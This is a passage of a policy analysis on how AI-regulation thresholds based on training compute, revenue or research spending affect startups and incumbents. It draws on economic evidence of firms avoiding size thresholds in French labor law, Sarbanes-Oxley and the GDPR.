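McCandlish answered on 4 December that a threshold of 10^25 would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This is plausible, but it does not answer Sacks's point about small firms, because a law that binds Anthropic can also burden startups. The size test is a better answer to that point.

Anthropic would gain from one set of national rules in place of several state laws, and from limits on the government's power to stop its models. When Anthropic published the framework, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web. Hashim thinks the leaked bill shows business interests winning out over safety.

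Sacks has interests too. He co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, and investors benefit when startups spend less on compliance. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also prefers to leave safety largely to product liability. Under that approach, startups would avoid the paperwork but could still face a ruinous lawsuit.

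OpenAI published a federal blueprint of its own on 2 June. It promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups but does not define the threshold. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls the blueprint's audits and pre-release tests a "tollbooth" that startups face when they try to enter the frontier tier. She argues that whether the blueprint entrenches incumbents depends on where the threshold is and who pays.

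### Ball's dilemma

The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that any compute threshold can stay at the right level for long. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that a fixed threshold covers more and more of the industry, including startups, as computation gets cheaper. Raising the threshold to exempt them would miss capable models, because developers keep learning to do more with less compute.

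Ball's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, compared with an outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Even a threshold of 10^25, low enough to cover GPT-4, would have missed the smaller models. Matching benchmark scores does not make two models equally dangerous, but the smaller models needed less than a tenth of the threshold's compute.

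Algorithms have become more efficient much faster than computing has become cheaper. Renting an H100 cost about as much in October 2026 as in early 2024, so cheaper chips have so far pushed few startups over a fixed threshold. But at the rate of algorithmic progress that CNAS estimated, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would need about 5 × 10^24 now, which is below even the proposed 10^25 threshold.

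For now, the greater risk is missing capable models, which favors Anthropic's lower number. A test of company size removes much of the opposite risk, regulating too broadly. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for a dangerous model may keep falling and suggests that a capability test might be needed later. It also wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. Whether that agency could also lower the revenue and spending thresholds would matter to startups.

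Ball also warned that developers might split a training run among several data centers. This would mainly defeat rules for cloud providers, because each provider would see only its own part of the run. A threshold that applies to the developer's total compute would still cover the run, though an inspector would find the total harder to verify.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

The compute threshold in Anthropic's framework has little effect on which companies are covered once the size test is applied. Few companies that train their own general-purpose models and earn $500 million from AI would stay below 10^25. The threshold mostly exempts businesses that sell products built on other companies' models.

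Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed going further and regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research, rather than individual models. This avoids much of the dilemma because, as under Michigan's spending test, a laboratory with a large research budget would stay covered even if it trained its models more efficiently.

The effect on a newcomer with no revenue depends on how quickly it spends its money. Under Anthropic's cutoff of $1 billion a year, a startup that had raised $3 billion and released nothing would be exempt if it spent the money evenly over four years, because its budget would be $750 million a year. If it spent the money over two years, its budget would be $1.5 billion a year, and it would have every duty of an incumbent before its first sale. The hypothetical $6 million would be 0.4 percent of that budget, which is unlikely to change the startup's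 plans.

At that level, a spending rule would hardly be a barrier to entry. It would also close the gap in SB 53 that lets the richest startups count as small. But the spending threshold matters, since the same $6 million would be 6 percent of the $100 million that triggers Michigan's bill.

A research-spending threshold is weak on safety because an efficient newcomer could build a dangerous model on a modest budget and have no obligations under the law. Research spending is also harder to define than a count of operations. A company near the cutoff could book some of its engineers under product development, and a carmaker with a large self-driving program might be covered unless the law said which research counts. Outsiders would have trouble checking how companies classified their spending, because private companies rarely publish their budgets.

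### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, needs no threshold. Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. TechSpot notes that the accord relies largely on technology companies policing themselves.

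Applying commitments only to a list of named companies is the simplest way to exempt newcomers. A company that has not signed the Accord has no commitments under it, whether its next model takes 10^24 or 10^27 operations to train, so it has no reason to cut a training run short to stay under a threshold. It also doesn't have to estimate its compute or determine whether the count includes synthetic data.

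The drawback is that the list does not change automatically as the market does. A startup that became a leading developer in 2027 would stay outside the Accord until it agreed to join, while a signatory that fell behind would still have its commitments. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies Reuters names, although both train large models. A law needs a general test because it has to cover companies that legislators have not heard of yet.

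The Accord could still raise costs for companies outside it. Six of the audit industry's richest customers were looking for auditors in the same month, and Illinois will require audits from 2028, so a smaller company may have to wait or pay more for an audit. Minimum standards for the signatories' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If large customers start asking every AI supplier to meet these standards, a startup could have to pay for controls that no law requires.

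## What size thresholds did in other industries

The compute thresholds now in force have applied for 16 months at most, and few companies are near them. Older rules on employment, securities and data protection apply to thousands of companies, so economists have enough data to measure how companies respond. Their studies show how companies avoid thresholds and how much data is needed to detect it.

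### French firms with 49 employees

French companies take on a long list of duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, start a profit-sharing plan and report their labor contracts to the government every month. Dismissing ten or more workers at once also becomes more expensive.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of these duties using tax records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007. In most countries, the number of firms falls steadily as size increases, following a power law, which is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. Among French manufacturers, the line breaks at 50 employees, with too many firms just below 50, too few between 50 and about 58, and somewhat fewer than the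 original line predicts at every larger size.

This bunching below the line shows how much firms will give up to avoid the duties. Suppose a manager would employ 53 people without the duties. Stopping at 49 loses the profit from four workers but saves the cost of the duties, so the manager will stop there if that profit is smaller than the cost. A manager who could profitably employ 100 people will accept the duties. For some firm in between, the two choices are equally good. Garicano and colleagues estimated that this firm would have 59 employees if it accepted the duties, which would cost it €13,863 a year. As a check, they compared the accounts of firms with 49 and 59 employees and found a difference in profit of €13,521.

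The shape of the break also distinguishes fixed costs from costs that grow with the firm. A purely fixed cost would produce the bunching and the gap, but it would not reduce the number of much larger firms. Because that number did fall, Garicano and colleagues concluded that most of the cost rises with each worker, like a 2.3 percent tax on wages. This estimate depends on how quickly they assumed firms become less efficient as they grow, and other assumptions gave results from 0.7 to 5.9 percent.

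In the main estimate, the duties cost a firm with 50 employees about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage, and a firm with 500 employees more than ten workers' yearly wages. The larger firm therefore pays about five times as much per worker. The entrenchment hypothesis instead assumes a fixed compliance cost, which would be lower per worker at larger firms. Small firms gained from the French rule because larger firms hired fewer people, which held wages down, and exempt firms got cheaper labor without paying for the duties. If wages adjusted fully, small firms' profits rose by about 7 percent.

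Some firms below the line did not benefit, however. Average productivity jumped just below 50 employees, which suggests that some firms stopping there could have grown. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47. The economy as a whole lost an estimated 1.3 percent of GDP assuming fully flexible wages, or 3.4 percent assuming more rigid wages like France's.

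The bunching is less clear in a second French dataset, built from records of individual workers, and even less clear when firm size is measured in full-time equivalents. Some firms might also have reported 49 employees while employing more. Garicano and colleagues doubt that misreporting explains much of the bunching, because it can lead to heavy fines and prison. They also cite studies of Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India in which firms grew more slowly just below a legal size limit, but the limit had little visible effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes.

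A compute threshold resembles the French rule because both depend on an input that the company chooses. But a manufacturer can stay at 49 employees for years, while an AI developer that wants to remain competitive will probably need more compute for its next model. The benefit to small French firms also seems unlikely to carry over to AI. Compliance is too small a part of an incumbent's spending to make it buy noticeably fewer chips, so chips are unlikely to become cheaper for newcomers.

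### US companies below $75 million

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made US public companies strengthen their internal financial controls. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to confirm that the controls work. Companies were exempt from the audit requirement if their public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. The exemption began as a delay, which regulators repeatedly extended until Congress made it permanent in 2010.

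The audit figures support the worry about fixed costs. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives median audit fees for companies that filed the new reports on internal controls for 2004. Fees were 1.14 percent of revenue for companies worth up to $75 million and 0.13 percent for those worth more than $1 billion. Among companies that did not file, small ones also paid proportionally more than large ones, so the new rule does not explain the whole gap. But among the smallest companies, filers paid 0.35 percentage points more than non-filers, compared with 0.06 among the largest.

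Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, looked for companies that stayed small to keep the exemption. They compared 806 exempt companies with 485 non-exempt companies worth less than $150 million. The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also reported lower earnings in the second quarter, when public float is measured under the law.

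Other researchers asked how many companies behaved this way. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, wrote a program to collect public float from companies' annual reports, producing nearly 161,000 observations from 1993 to 2015. Each observation is one company in one year. The test had three steps:

- count the observations in each $1 million band between $50 million and $150 million;
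- fit a smooth curve to the bands, leaving out those from $66 million to $83 million, where avoidance could have changed the counts;
- compare the actual number just below $75 million with the number on the curve.

From 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million, but there were 1,272. The excess of 151 is statistically significant but small, at about 12 a year. It implies that companies would reduce their float by at most $1.2 million, or 1.6 percent of the threshold, to stay exempt. There was no bunching before 2003 and almost none after 2009.

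Dharmapala thinks these results cast doubt on claims that the rules were very burdensome, but warns that bunching alone cannot measure their cost. A company may accept an expensive rule because avoiding it would cost more. Some companies may also have left the stock market. Using figures from another study, Dharmapala calculates that about 12 more small companies a year went private through acquisitions after Sarbanes-Oxley than before. An AI startup that sold itself to an incumbent to escape compliance costs would likewise be missing from a count of models near a threshold.

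A company whose float had passed $75 million stayed in the regulated group until its float fell below $50 million. Similarly, under California's SB 53, a company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer indefinitely. Under both rules, companies have the strongest reason to avoid the threshold before they first cross it. Companies can also use their discretion over what to count. Dharmapala cites a 2016 study in which companies facing higher audit costs classified more of their shares as belonging to insiders. An AI developer could use similar discretion in deciding whether to include abandoned runs or synthetic data in its compute total.

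The exemption also had costs for others. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that it saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, while misreported internal controls cost $719 million. A large saving for newcomers therefore doesn't by itself show that an exemption is worthwhile. For AI, the saving would have to be weighed against the harm from dangerous models that nobody had to test, which is much harder to estimate.

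### Apps and web suppliers under the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, has no size threshold comparable to the French or American ones. It applies to any business that handles Europeans' personal data, from a one-person app business to Google. It should therefore be a good test of whether small companies suffer when a rule does not exempt them.

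Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). More than a third of available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the missing entrants would have included successful products. The researchers used a model of the app market to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

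The GDPR applies to companies anywhere in the world that handle Europeans' data, so there was no clear comparison group of unaffected apps. Kollnig and Binns (2022) argued in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that apps disappeared mainly because Google was removing outdated and low-quality ones from its store at the time. More than 116,000 apps vanished from Google's store in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store had no similar collapse. Google's stricter reviews and changed search rankings might also explain part of the fall in new apps.

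Kollnig and Binns raise a strong objection to the figure for apps that disappeared, but it does not show that the GDPR had no effect, and they do not claim that it does. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Google's deletions do not affect these answers, though the survey missed developers who had already left the business. The GDPR probably did lead to the loss of some apps, but the survey does not show that the loss was anywhere near a third.

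The GDPR also affected companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) suggested that a privacy law could help large suppliers because they have more resources for compliance and because websites may prefer them for their better products. In their published results, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the researchers tracked the suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for EU visitors and were more likely to keep the largest ones. Market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly among suppliers that used personal data.

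That is some of the best evidence for entrenchment in any of the three fields, but it mainly covers the short run. Janßen and colleagues note that both this study and a separate one found that the fall in suppliers was temporary. The increase in concentration also doesn't show that small suppliers had failed to comply, because websites may have dropped suppliers they could do without.

The GDPR's effect on apps is a poor guide to what would happen above a compute threshold. An app can cost very little to make and earn very little, so a modest compliance cost may stop it. A developer that has budgeted $14 million for a training run is much less likely to give up over a small cost. The GDPR also threatened app revenue by restricting the use of personal data for advertising, whereas a compute threshold does not limit how a company earns money. The closest AI parallel is the EU's lighter duties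 for general-purpose models, which many more small developers have to meet.

The behavior of websites is more relevant. A bank choosing an AI supplier might prefer an incumbent with a published safety framework and a yearly audit to a startup that has neither, even though the law exempts the startup from both. Some US companies exempt from section 404(b) chose to comply with it anyway. An AI startup could comply voluntarily too, but it would then pay much of the cost that the exemption was supposed to remove.

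### Too few models near the line

Cohere's 2024 policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* warned that compute thresholds could encourage developers to game them. A test like Dharmapala's would be the natural way to check whether they do, but it needs many models close to the threshold.

The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is that developers will have trained 84 models with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Dharmapala's range from $66 million to $75 million corresponds to compute between 8.8 × 10^24 and 10^25. If the 84 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models just below 10^25 are equally common, that range would contain about five models. An excess as large as the one after Sarbanes-Oxley would add less than one model.

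Chance alone would put ten or more models in that range about 3 percent of the time. Avoidance would therefore have to roughly double the number of models just below the threshold before a researcher could be fairly confident that it was real. The sample is also small at the American threshold. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that this projection may be too high.

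Researchers would also need to know how many models to expect near the threshold without the rule. Dharmapala could check that there was no bunching at $75 million in the decade before the law. But AI developers have changed their methods and budgets so quickly that models from 2023 are a poor guide to what they would have built in 2026 without the rule. The thresholds are also round numbers, which can attract companies for reasons unrelated to regulation. For example, the startup Inflection announced in 2023, before the EU's act became law, that it had trained Inflection-2 with 10^25 operations.

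### Are public compute estimates precise enough?

Garicano and colleagues show that measurement error can hide bunching. Employee numbers in their main data had an estimated error of 0.12, measured as a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. Bunching was still visible in their charts at an error of 0.15 but almost impossible to see at 0.5.

Estimates of training compute are much less precise. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three grades of confidence, each with a range that should contain the true figure 90 percent of the time. The table converts these ranges to the French scale, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. It also includes the 30 percent error that the EU guidelines allow in a provider's own estimate, treated as a 90 percent range.

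| Measurement | True figure usually within a factor of | Error on the French scale |
|---|---|---|
| French employee numbers | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| EU providers' own estimates | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| Level that hides the French bunching | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Epoch AI, "Confident" | 3 | 0.67 |
| Epoch AI, "Likely" | 10 | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, "Speculative" | 31 | 2.1 |

Even the best grade of estimate is too imprecise to reveal bunching like that in France. Some estimates in that grade, such as the one for DeepSeek-V3, are far more precise than the range suggests because the developer published the model's size and training data. But a test limited to such models would leave out most of the leading American ones, and a company that deliberately stayed below a threshold might be especially reluctant to publish its figures.

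For many closed models, Epoch AI has to estimate training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold. The method is especially bad at detecting developers who cut compute slightly to stay under a threshold, since a 3 percent reduction would hardly change a model's scores.

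Judgment can also decide whether a model is counted as above or below the threshold. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Because the model outperformed its predecessor, Epoch AI assumed that it had used at least as much compute as the predecessor and recorded 10^25 instead. That may well be right, but a researcher looking for models just below the threshold would miss this one because of the assumption. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that were probably below it but might not be.

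Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning separately from a model's main training compute, whereas the EU guidelines and SB 53 count the two together. Two models with the same main training compute in the database could therefore be on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

Public estimates are therefore not precise enough for a bunching test. Providers' own figures probably are, if providers don't use the permitted margin of error to choose a convenient figure. Regulators would also need figures for models below the threshold, but the EU's notification rule covers only models above it. The Commission could ask for the rest, since its guidelines call for providers near the threshold to track their compute.

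Even with better figures, there would still be too few models, so a regulator might learn more from individual developers' training plans. These could show that a developer cut a run short to avoid the duties. A developer that planned around the threshold from the start would be harder to catch, because its finished model would match its plan.
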